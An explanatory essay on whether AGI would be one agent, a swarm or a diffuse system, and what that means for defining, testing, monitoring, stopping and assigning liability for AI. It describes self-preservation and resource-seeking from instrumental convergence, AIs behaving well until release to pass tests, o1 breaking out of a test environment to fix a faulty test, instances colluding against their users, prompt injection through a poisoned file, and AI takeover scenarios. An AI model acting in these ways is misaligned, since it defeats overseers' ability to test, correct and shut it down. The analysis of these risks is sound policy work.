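# One agent, a swarm or a distributed system: what form AGI might take and why it matters for regulation

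## What the question is and why the law needs an answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. Researchers have long argued about when it might arrive. They also disagree about whether it would be one agent with its own goals, a large group of agents that divide the work, or general ability spread so widely across programs, machines and people that nobody could identify a single thing that has it.

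Engineers can leave that disagreement open until someone builds an AGI. Legislators who want rules in place before then must describe something they have never seen, because a statute has to specify what it applies to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes a wider "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. When the form of AGI is also uncertain, lawmakers can be right about a danger and still attach the duty to the wrong object.

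Courts and regulators have already met small versions of this problem. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the application rather than the underlying model, because components that the developers had put around the model had elicited the output. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model behind it. OpenAI got the ban lifted by adding disclosures to the service, although the data may well have stayed embedded in the model.

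### The terms

Definitions of AGI describe what it can do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines it as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, is more demanding and defines it as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Neither definition specifies how many parts the system has or who runs them. Genewein and colleagues think the likely form of AGI is clearer than it used to be, though still uncertain. They allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They also require it to outperform large groups of human experts, a standard so high that they don't need to say where an individual ends and a collective begins.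 That is sensible in a forecast, but legislators have to draw the line because a court order must apply to somebody.

A *model* is a file of numbers, called weights, that is produced by training and turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. To make the model useful, a company loads it on to computers and adds components such as an interface, filters and stored documents. The result is an *AI system*. Sun and colleagues, who screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, propose the same boundary, with the trained weights and their architecture counted as the model and everything else as part of the system. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and the boundary between the two was often unclear.

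An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation, task and memory. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, suggest thinking of it as roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same model have the same weights but can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. Where one instance ends and another begins is partly a matter of convention. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, asking a chatbot to regenerate its reply creates a new instance.

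The number of instances may also grow very large. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective computing power by 10 billion, enough to run 10 billion instances for every one that runs today, which is more than the number of people alive. This calculation assumes that the past decade's trends continue for another decade and that developers do not use the extra computing power for larger models, so it is best taken as an illustration of scale.

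An *agent* is a system that represents its surroundings, has goals and acts to reach them. In commercial products the word has a more modest meaning, a model that a company has set up to use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and to carry out tasks with little supervision. In the older legal sense, an agent is someone with authority to act for another, the *principal*. In AI, *principal* has come to mean the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts. An agent in the engineer's sense need not be one in the lawyer's sense. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and had permission to act, but do not settle who is legally responsible for it.

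A *coordinator*, which engineers usually call an orchestrator, is an agent that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents and combines the results. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. The coordinator sends a second agent to search for market news and company filings, a third to extract revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth to analyse the trends by running code. It then writes the report from their results. In this example, none of the four agents could have produced the report alone.

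### Units, boundaries and bodies

Arguments about the form of AGI often conflate three independent questions: how many units make decisions, where the system's boundary lies, and whether it has a body.

How many units make decisions depends on whether the choices and the goals behind them come together in one place, not on how many machines are involved. A conversation with one chatbot can move between chips in several data centres and still be one conversation for all practical purposes, while a single computer can run a dozen agents with conflicting instructions.

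A system's boundary separates the programs, data stores, tools and people that are part of it from those that only supply it. A sealed test network has a clear boundary even if it contains a thousand agents, while a single agent has a vague one if it rents tools from other companies and pays people to run errands. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network of agents AGI, in a weaker sense, if it handed narrow or physical jobs to human specialists but kept control of the objectives and coordination. A capability test can't determine whether those specialists are part of the AGI or its contractors.

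An AI is software that can run on any sufficiently powerful computer. Genewein and colleagues expect advanced AI to take on virtual or robotic bodies as needed, including fleets of robots spread over long distances. One agent might steer a thousand drones, or several agents might share control of one robot. An inspector therefore cannot tell from a visible body how many agents there are or where the system ends.

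### The three candidate forms

A *unified agent* would be an AGI with one set of goals and one place where it makes decisions, however many machines it runs on. Its copies and tools would all serve those goals.

A *swarm* would be many agents that divide work and exchange information, with or without a coordinator. The group as a whole would have the general ability, and its members might come from one developer or many.

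In a *formless distributed system*, general ability would be spread across services, agents, machines and people, with no stable boundary or shared goal. People could use that ability, and be harmed by it, without anyone being able to identify which object had it.

People typically define AGI in terms of individual agency, as Bullard, a DeepMind research scientist, observes in the talk *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*. Other views now have prominent advocates, some of them at the same company. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents", and Tomašev and colleagues at one point describe AGI as a "state of affairs" and not an entity. A recent example of a swarm is the July 2026 incident in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in activity against the AI platform Hugging Face, as Shivam reports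 in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

### How many AIs?

Suppose the owner of a small business asks an AI assistant to move the firm's accounts to new software. The assistant is a coordinator built on company A's model. It starts 20 copies of itself, each converting one part of the records. It also calls one instance of company B's model to check the tax codes and one instance of company C's model to translate letters to foreign suppliers. An hour later the coordinator reports that the job is done, and the copies shut down. The next morning the owner finds that a payment has gone to the wrong account.

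The number of AIs that did the work depends on what counts as one AI. There were 23 instances (the coordinator, its 20 copies and the two from outside), three models and three developers. One user was the principal for the whole job. There was perhaps one system, since the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI system as a setup that combines "one or more AI models" with other components. Someone who looks at the contracts might instead count three systems, one from each company.

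The number of agents is harder to determine. If B's instance only answered questions and C's only translated, they are more like reference books than agents, which leaves 21. If the copies just pursue the coordinator's goal, those 21 might be one agent, but only as long as they all keep to that goal. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's file could redirect one copy while the other 20 carried on as before, and there would then be two agents. Blycha and colleagues use a definition broad enough to cover both a copy that an agent makes of itself and a group of agents acting together. If all 23 instances act as agents, their definition gives 24, because the group also counts as one.

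Each of these answers is correct, but they count different things, because the word "AI" can refer to any of those things. The answers also change over time. When the job ends, the 20 copies no longer exist, but company A's model still does, and thousands of other customers may be using it.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) tells a longer story of the same kind, set in 2030. A user lets an AI agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on another company's model, and works with a cluster of cheap open-source agents and the household's voice assistant. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the routing. The story is invented and deliberately awkward, but the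 legal difficulty does not depend on its details. Investigators need to trace an act to a principal to find the responsible person, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They also need to know which AIs belong together to change how the AIs behave, which the paper calls "thick" identity.

### What the law does to its object

A legal regime for AGI would have to do at least five things, and the form AGI takes affects each of them.

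- *Define it.* A developer can comply only after working out whether the rule covers what it has built, and a definition written for one model gives no clear answer about a job that three models share.
- *Test it before release.* A tester needs a finished object, and a group that forms only in use, out of agents that each passed their own tests, has no release date.
- *Monitor it.* Inspectors have to know whether to watch one model's outputs or the messages that pass among many instances on several companies' computers.
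- *Stop it.* Switching off a coordinator may leave its copies running, and no one company controls the instances of all three models.
- *Hold someone liable for it.* A court needs to connect the harm to an act and the act to a person, which is difficult when the harm came from a combination of steps that looked harmless one at a time.

The misdirected payment shows why no single unit works for all five. If the cause was a flaw in company A's model, every instance of that model shares it, and the remedy is to correct or withdraw the model. If one copy read a poisoned file, the fault lies with that instance, and the other 20 may be sound. If each copy did its part correctly but the coordinator divided the records badly, inspecting the individual copies would not reveal the fault. Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for AI instances modelled on those in aviation, where a tail number identifies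 one particular Boeing 747 and links to its maintenance history, while other information applies to all 747s. The AI identifiers could also record which instance created which.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends identifiers that distinguish between instances of the same model, and logs of every action and handover in the chain. These records would help most with monitoring and with finding a liable person. But such measures are new, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to know whether identity schemes for agents would be effective or practical at scale.

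Good records only partly solve the problems of testing and stopping AGI. Tomašev and colleagues note that standard evaluations could show that a single AGI had arrived. A network might reach that level gradually, and they suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve a wide range of tasks none of their members can solve alone. To halt such a network safely, overseers would need to track all the work its agents had passed to one another. Someone must also have the authority to order the shutdown, and Chan and colleagues observe that even with today's systems, it may be unclear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning one.

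One simple approach to liability is to hold whoever is responsible for a group's coordinator liable for everything the group does, with or without fault. Blycha and colleagues treat this as an open legal question. They warn that unless the risk can be managed and insured, its scale would discourage people from using agents at all. The approach also assumes that the group has an identifiable coordinator.

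## The view that AGI will be one unified agent

Many early writers on the dangers of advanced AI pictured a single machine with a single purpose. If they were right, most of the difficulty of counting AIs would disappear, because every instance and tool would belong to one agent, whose goals would explain what they all did.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the most extreme version of this outcome the *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can both prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The best-known example, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, but a democratic world republic would also qualify. Bostrom had written in a 1998 mailing-list message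 that the concept "does not imply a unity of mind". The term describes how power is distributed rather than how an AI is organised, so a singleton could contain millions of agents that disagree about nearly everything, and many unified agents could exist in the world at once.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He bases this partly on the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. He also expects that whoever made a decisive breakthrough in AI could use the lead to keep everyone else from catching up.

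Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the current case for this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which tells the story of Sable, a single AI with no equal. In the book's online supplement, they defend that choice by noting that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap, and ChatGPT were each more or less alone in their class on release (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). They also argue that small differences can have large effects, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 neutrons on average, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 130 after a hundred generations, but at 1.02 they grow to more than 7,000. They suspect that a similar threshold lies between today's AIs and AIs that could develop their own technologies.

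They acknowledge that competitors caught up with ChatGPT, so the example shows that a lead can open up but not that it lasts. They also say that their argument does not depend on the example. It matters little to them whether one AI or a collection of AIs carries out a plan to take power from humanity. The distinction matters a good deal to someone drafting a statute, and for that purpose the case for unity needs other arguments.

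### Coherence and the money pump

Suppose that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange a thing for one they like better. If they start with A, they will pay a trader $1 to swap it for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. They now have A again and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a version in which only the last trade costs anything, which is enough to leave them worse off.

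No set of scores could represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. To be safe from the trader, an agent has to rank its options consistently. Decision theorists represent such a ranking with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total. This is called maximising expected utility.

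Inconsistent choices can be wasteful even without a trader to exploit them. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one child, while $10,000 spent on training nurses in hygiene saves an expected 100 lives. If the administrator pays for the transplant and refuses the training, switching to the training would save 99 more people and leave $990,000 to spend. Only someone who puts a consistent price on a life avoids such waste. Yudkowsky grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but adds that an AI far cleverer than people might still look consistent to them because they could not spot its mistakes.

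According to the argument for a unified agent, theorems show that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a *dominated strategy*, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Sufficiently advanced AIs, the argument continues, will not choose such strategies, so they will act as if they had a single utility function, and therefore one set of goals, whatever goes on inside them.

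Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no such theorems exist. The most famous candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It does not address whether breaking an axiom leaves an agent worse off. Thornley focuses on the axiom of *completeness*, under which an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and they do not maximise expected utility.

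A trader could try to exploit the gap with two trades. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, trades them for the album, and then trades the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy it keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and dollar it gave up. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, it never has to act against a preference, and no one can use the gap to take its money.

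One commenter answered with a short proof that an agent that cannot be money-pumped has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having no circular preferences is a much weaker condition than having a utility function. The commenter thought that coherence alone is not enough to make the case for AI risk, since someone must also explain why the AI would have goals at all.

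*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives a different reply. It treats an agent with preferential gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a change. In their example, John and David share a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John vetoes the first exchange and David vetoes the second. They would do better to sign a contract in advance in which each gives up his veto with some probability. To keep the contract fair, they set the probabilities so that they eat anchovy as often as before. The only net change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of utility maximisers has an incentive to keep making such contracts until it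 behaves like a single utility maximiser. If that is right, a swarm would tend to turn into a unified agent.

Thornley objected in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the friends lose out only because they follow a short-sighted veto rule, and that an agent with gaps in its preferences could follow other rules. Wentworth and Lorell note that the bargain could fail if the members disagreed about which offers were likely, or if negotiations broke down. Their motivating example suggests that such failures are common. Wentworth had wondered what utility function the world's financial markets maximise, but he and Lorell report that most economists deny that real markets behave like a single agent. Traders are skilled at writing contracts and have had centuries to do it. Wentworth and Lorell reply that anyone who could arrange the missing contracts would get rich. AIs might bargain more easily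 than people do, but no theorem guarantees it.

In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell use no trades. They consider an agent that moves step by step through a world without chance and cares only about where it ends up. Suppose it could go anywhere at each step but always stays where it is. It then chooses A over B when it starts at A, and B over A when it starts at B. A goal about the final position can explain this only if the agent values all positions equally. The result depends on the agent caring only about the end, because if it can also care about the steps along the way, any behaviour is optimal for some goal. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace gives the example of a passenger who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not pumped money out of the passenger, because the passenger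 wanted the trip.

Grace nonetheless thinks that coherence exerts some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, and that seems the most the argument can support. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* lists conditions that must hold for this pressure to have any effect, including that the risk of loss is large enough for the system to prioritise it and that the system or its developers can change its preferences. The argument would be much weaker if AIs became far more capable without becoming more consistent, and Sohl-Dickstein (2023) found signs that smarter entities, from animals to machine learning models, tend to be less coherent.

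### Instrumental convergence

*Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of very different final goals to give an agent the same intermediate ones. For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can would have reasons to acquire computers, to stay on and to keep its goal as it is, although nobody gave it any of those aims. More computers would give it more digits, and it would stop calculating them if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is to cure a disease or make a profit.

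*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) is the classic statement of the argument. Omohundro expects sufficiently advanced AIs of any design to have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro predicts that goal-seeking systems will try to model their own workings and improve themselves, and that in doing so they will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. On this account, an AI that started out incoherent would make itself into a unified agent because it was trying to improve itself, a motive that the coherence argument lacks.

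Instrumental convergence also explains how a unified agent might become a singleton. An agent that wants to keep its resources has a reason to prevent rivals from arising, and with a large enough lead it would be able to. Without such a lead, instrumental convergence supports a world of many agents equally well. A thousand AIs with different goals would each have reasons to gather resources and protect their own aims, and they would get in one another's way. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would be no safer among a thousand AIs if none of them cared about people. That may be true, but it leaves open how many AIs there would be.

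An agent can also have a reason to do something without doing it. Omohundro's qualification allows for designers to counteract the drives, and Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to do so. Roughly, an agent with no preference between shutting down and carrying on has no reason to resist the off switch. The proposal fails if agents tend to close their gaps, which is partly why Wentworth and Lorell wrote their reply. A more basic doubt is whether AIs need to have goals of their own at all. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) argues that people expect an intelligent system to pursue its own goals because every intelligence they have known until now came from biological evolution.

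The argument would be much weaker if capable AIs, without special training to do so, generally passed up easy chances to gain access or avoid shutdown during long tasks. Instances already stop without protest when a job is done, but this proves little, because an agent that cares about a result has no reason to keep a particular instance running after it has secured the result, or when another copy can finish the work.

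### Why agents might outcompete tools

Developers could try to avoid this by building AIs that only answer questions and leave every action to people. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern (2016), a pseudonymous essayist, argues that such *tool AIs* would lose out to *agent AIs*, which act on their own and learn from the results. An agent would be worth more to its owner because it does not have to wait for a person to approve each step. Gwern also expects an agent to be more intelligent, because it can learn how to learn and can try things out to see what works, while a tool AI can only give information.

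In a related argument, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that make use of computation eventually work best, by a large margin. Researchers tend to design as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical project takes, the general method overtakes the hand-built one. Someone who expects a unified agent can infer that a system trained as a whole will outperform a set of modules whose division of labour people designed.

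Gwern's forecast about the market has held up well. Yudkowsky and Soares list 2025 announcements in which OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google promoted agents, and observe that longer tasks require an AI to take more initiative. They also claim that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more "driven", and cite OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. Critics reply that most of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, and comparatively little from training it to act.

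Even if agents do beat tools, that would not determine how many agents there will be. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved roughly 700 OpenAI agents, all of them agents in the commercial sense. Sutton's lesson doesn't settle the number either. It is an argument against a division of labour that engineers design by hand, but a group of agents that learns how to divide its work, and does better with more computing power, is also a general method. The integration argument would fail outright if a collection of bounded services, such as the engineer Eric Drexler has proposed, could match an integrated agent on long and unfamiliar tasks at a similar cost.

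### Copies

A million instances look like a crowd, but defenders of the unified view deny that they are one in any important sense. Training shapes a model's goals and stores them in its weights. Every instance of the model has the same weights, so every instance has the same goals. Instances with the same goals have no reason to compete, and each can predict fairly well what the others will do. On this reasoning one should count models and ignore instances. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, did so in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. If between one and five companies each run a million copies of their best one to three AIs, Kokotajlo said, "basically 10 minds" get to decide almost everything. (The figures allow for anything from one mind to 15.)

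The weak point in the argument is the step from the same weights to the same goals. Suppose the buyer and the seller of a house each have an instance of the same model negotiate the price. Both instances are disposed to serve whoever instructs them, so they have opposite aims. The argument works only if the weights also contain goals that do not depend on the user, and if those goals prevail when they conflict with instructions. It would be strong evidence for the argument if the two instances quietly agreed on a price that suited the model and neither client. It would count against the argument if instances reliably worked against each other when their users' interests conflicted, or diverged as they built up separate memories.

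### Approval before release

If AGI were a unified agent that came from a single model, legislators would know what to regulate and when. The model would be tested before release, and a regulator would approve or refuse it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed such a scheme in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compares frontier models to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", technologies that are essential to the economy but can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated, and proposes a regulator based on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

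Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain threshold of training computation. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. It would look at four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, or reverse its release, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the proposal goes much further than President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which only encouraged companies to share models with government auditors a month before release.

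Amodei runs Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate, and he earlier argued for less regulation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, so rules written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He reports that Anthropic had this trouble with its own voluntary safety policy. In his account, when a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, items that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A company can revise its own policy far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Amodei therefore favoured transparency laws until the risks became clearer, which he believes has now happened.

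The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dismissed the idea as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. They disagree about cost and delay, and their disagreement would be much the same whatever form AGI took.

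The form AGI takes matters more to what the test can establish. Amodei's essay imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" rather than a unified agent, with 10 million of its 100 million members working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, and so on. The scheme assumes that examining the model reveals enough about how its instances will behave. That is reasonable if the copies argument is sound, and partly reasonable even if it fails, since instances with different aims still share the model's abilities and flaws. But some accidents come from how machines that each work properly interact, and aviation does not rely on design approval alone to prevent them. The FAA also licenses pilots and runs air traffic control, and Amodei's list has no counterpart to either.

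Instrumental convergence implies that an AI with goals of its own, unlike an aircraft, would have a reason to behave well until its release. Test results would therefore be least trustworthy for the AIs that most need testing. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly give little weight to any assurances that AIs offer "when they're young". Amodei accepts that the comparison with aircraft may stop holding. The most powerful systems could come to resemble weaponisable nuclear materials, perhaps relatively soon, and governments might then need more aggressive measures than any in the proposal.

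## The view that AGI will be a swarm of agents

Amodei's proposal would test one model at a time, so it could miss an AGI whose general ability came from many agents working together, each built on a model that had passed its test. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *patchwork AGI*, in which no agent is general alone. They set out the hypothesis in December 2025 and revised their paper in May 2026. They argue that this form of AGI is plausible enough to prepare for, though they do not predict it. They also argue that most safety methods, including the usual ways of training a model on human feedback, assume one powerful system that a single institution develops and can test.

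### How the parts would add up

When the paper appeared, models could reason at PhD level on some hard problems but still make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Agents differ even more than models, because developers give them different tools and *scaffolding*, the code and instructions that lead a model through a type of task. Scaffolding that improves an agent's work in one field can make it worse in others. Tomašev and colleagues expect these differences to produce a network of specialists that can make up for one another's weaknesses.

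Bullard proposes studying collective agency in AI with *coalitional skill games*, a tool from game theory. In the basic version, each agent has a set of skills and each task requires a set of skills. A group can do a task if its members together have all the required skills, or R ⊆ S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ, where R is the set the task requires and S₁ to Sₙ are the members' sets. A patchwork AGI would be a group that can do practically every task people can do, although no single member can.

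In Tomašev and colleagues' example of the financial report, agent A coordinates the work and writes the report, B searches, C extracts figures and D analyses trends. D needs C's figures for its analysis, and B, C and D all need A to plan their work and use the results in the report.

The formula leaves out the work of combining the skills. A has to see that the figures must come before the trends, and should notice if C has misread a filing. In a larger network, the agents would pass each task to whichever was most skilled at it or had the best tools. If none was good enough, they would break the task into smaller pieces, restate it or work on it together. But a coordinator that could do this for any task would already be close to an AGI. It would be a unified agent, and the other agents would be little more than its tools. Tomašev and colleagues say only that it is "not inconceivable" that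 a patchwork could also form with no central coordinator, if agents borrowed or bought skills from one another directly.

Agents also need to find and connect to one another. Linking every pair among 100 agents separately would take 4,950 custom connections, but with a shared standard each agent needs only one. Two existing standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 to connect AI systems to sources of data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents exchange requests. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of such protocols may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents themselves.

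Cost is the remaining part of the mechanism. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are hard. A frontier model costs $1 a task, a specialist model costs 10 cents but can do only the easy ones, and deciding where to send each task costs 2 cents. Using the frontier model for everything would cost $1,000. Using both would cost $210: $100 for the hard tasks, $90 for the easy ones and $20 for the sorting. With savings like that, firms would build networks of agents without anyone intending to create an AGI.

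Some people would deny that a bundle of specialists is intelligent at all, because real intelligence compresses what it learns and applies it by analogy to other fields. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) replies that human intelligence is itself mostly brittle expertise in particular domains, so an "archipelago" of expert systems would count as intelligent too. This is a fair point about the word "intelligence", but it does less to show that the archipelago would be general. People regularly face tasks for which no specialist exists, such as running a business in the first weeks of a pandemic, and they usually manage. To be general, an archipelago would have to handle such tasks by recombining the specialists it had.

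### Recognising a patchwork

Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that solve a wide range of tasks their members cannot, so a group that only produced excellent financial reports would not qualify. They would also look at which agents work together. Overseers could map the exchanges between agents and search for dense, persistent clusters that may be forming an "intelligence core". A sudden jump in what a cluster can do would be more worrying if its members were also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. Density alone would be weak evidence, since a busy payroll department would form a dense cluster too. The members are also hard to track because operators can delete, restart and copy agents, and agents can create more agents, so a cluster might last for months while all its members were replaced several times.

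A patchwork might have no clear moment of arrival, whereas a developer knows the day it finishes training a single model. The patchwork could acquire skills one at a time as firms connected more agents. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with electricity and information technology, which took years to raise productivity because organisations first had to rearrange their work. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but if common standards bring the cost close to zero, it could grow complex faster than anyone can build safeguards. The change could also be abrupt if someone introduced a much better coordinator for assigning tasks to agents already in use.

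*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) explores that last possibility in a mathematical model of agents that share task queues, code and limited computing power. When two agents do the same thing at once, they interfere with each other, so both gain by taking different roles. A division of labour emerges once coordination is good enough, and an operator can reach that point by improving only the routing, the protocols or the clarity of the messages. Because the agents themselves don't change, tests of individual agents would not detect the transition. In the model, crude agents can sustain a coder and a reviewer but not a whole organisation. The model shows that an undetected transition is possible in principle, but not that real networks are near one. In June 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) invited funding applications for research on questions that still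 included how collective capabilities emerge and how to detect dangerous ones.

### Ants, neurons and copies

The idea is older than the patchwork paper. *The gathering swarm* (Gharbawi, 2025), an essay on the Bank of England's staff blog, criticises the assumption that AGI will be a single, identifiable entity. Gharbawi, whose views are not necessarily the Bank's, starts with examples from nature. Ants coordinate by *stigmergy*, in which each ant changes its surroundings, for example by leaving a chemical trail, and other ants respond to the change. This lets a colony build and navigate without a leader. Billions of neurons together produce thought, though no single neuron is intelligent. Bratton and colleagues make a similar comparison with the evolution of multicellular life.

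These analogies show that simple parts can make an intelligent whole, but not that software agents will. Evolution selected ants and neurons over a very long time for how well they worked together, and nobody has selected the world's commercial agents for that. The brain is also an awkward example for the swarm view, because most people would call a person one agent despite the billions of parts in their brain.

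Gharbawi's technological examples include systems that manage logistics, trading and traffic signals, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached expert level at the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar's many agents trained against one another, but only one of them played in each match, so it is better evidence for training in groups than for acting in groups. Gharbawi concedes that none of these systems has the agency that general intelligence requires. The essay argues more persuasively that firms might prefer a distributed system because they could replace one part without stopping the rest, and other parts could compensate for a failure. The danger is fragmentation, in which parts of the system develop conflicting goals. Gharbawi replies that human societies face the same problem and contain it with shared norms and institutions.

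Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). The AIs in Ngo's collective do not have to be narrow. Even a developer that trained a single AGI would have strong reasons to copy it many times to get more work done, and to let the copies share what they learned. Ngo points out that humans gained their power over chimpanzees because millions of people built up a culture over many generations, not because any one person was clever enough to take over the world.

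Ngo distinguishes such a collective from a single AGI made of modules that a developer trains together, and also from Drexler's interlinked AI services. Members of a collective work together roughly as people do, which affects safety in several ways. They need a common language, so people may find their exchanges easier to read than the signals inside one large network. They can reorganise themselves more easily than a brain can rewire itself. Their goals may differ, making the group less single-minded, although competition among them could also push it towards dangerous behaviour. If the group does something wrong, it is hard to work out which member to retrain.

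Ngo does not think that collectives always work better. Modules that a developer trains together fit together more closely, and he expects that a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. The case for a collective therefore depends on what is practical to build and run, which may change as the technology does.

### When a swarm is itself an agent

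The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some collectives are agents in their own right. List explains the account in *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), a conversation with Matija Franklin, who is one of the authors of the patchwork paper. A group has to meet three conditions:

- it represents its surroundings
- it has goals
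- it can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals.

A crowd moving through a railway station is not a group agent. It may have properties that no individual has, such as the lanes that form when people walk in opposite directions, but it has no picture of the station and no destination of its own, even though everyone in it has both. A corporation can be a group agent because its accounts and reports record what it takes to be true, its board sets its goals, and its staff, contracts and money allow it to act. All of this can continue after any employee leaves. List gives the example of the Roman Catholic Church, one of the oldest group agents still in existence.

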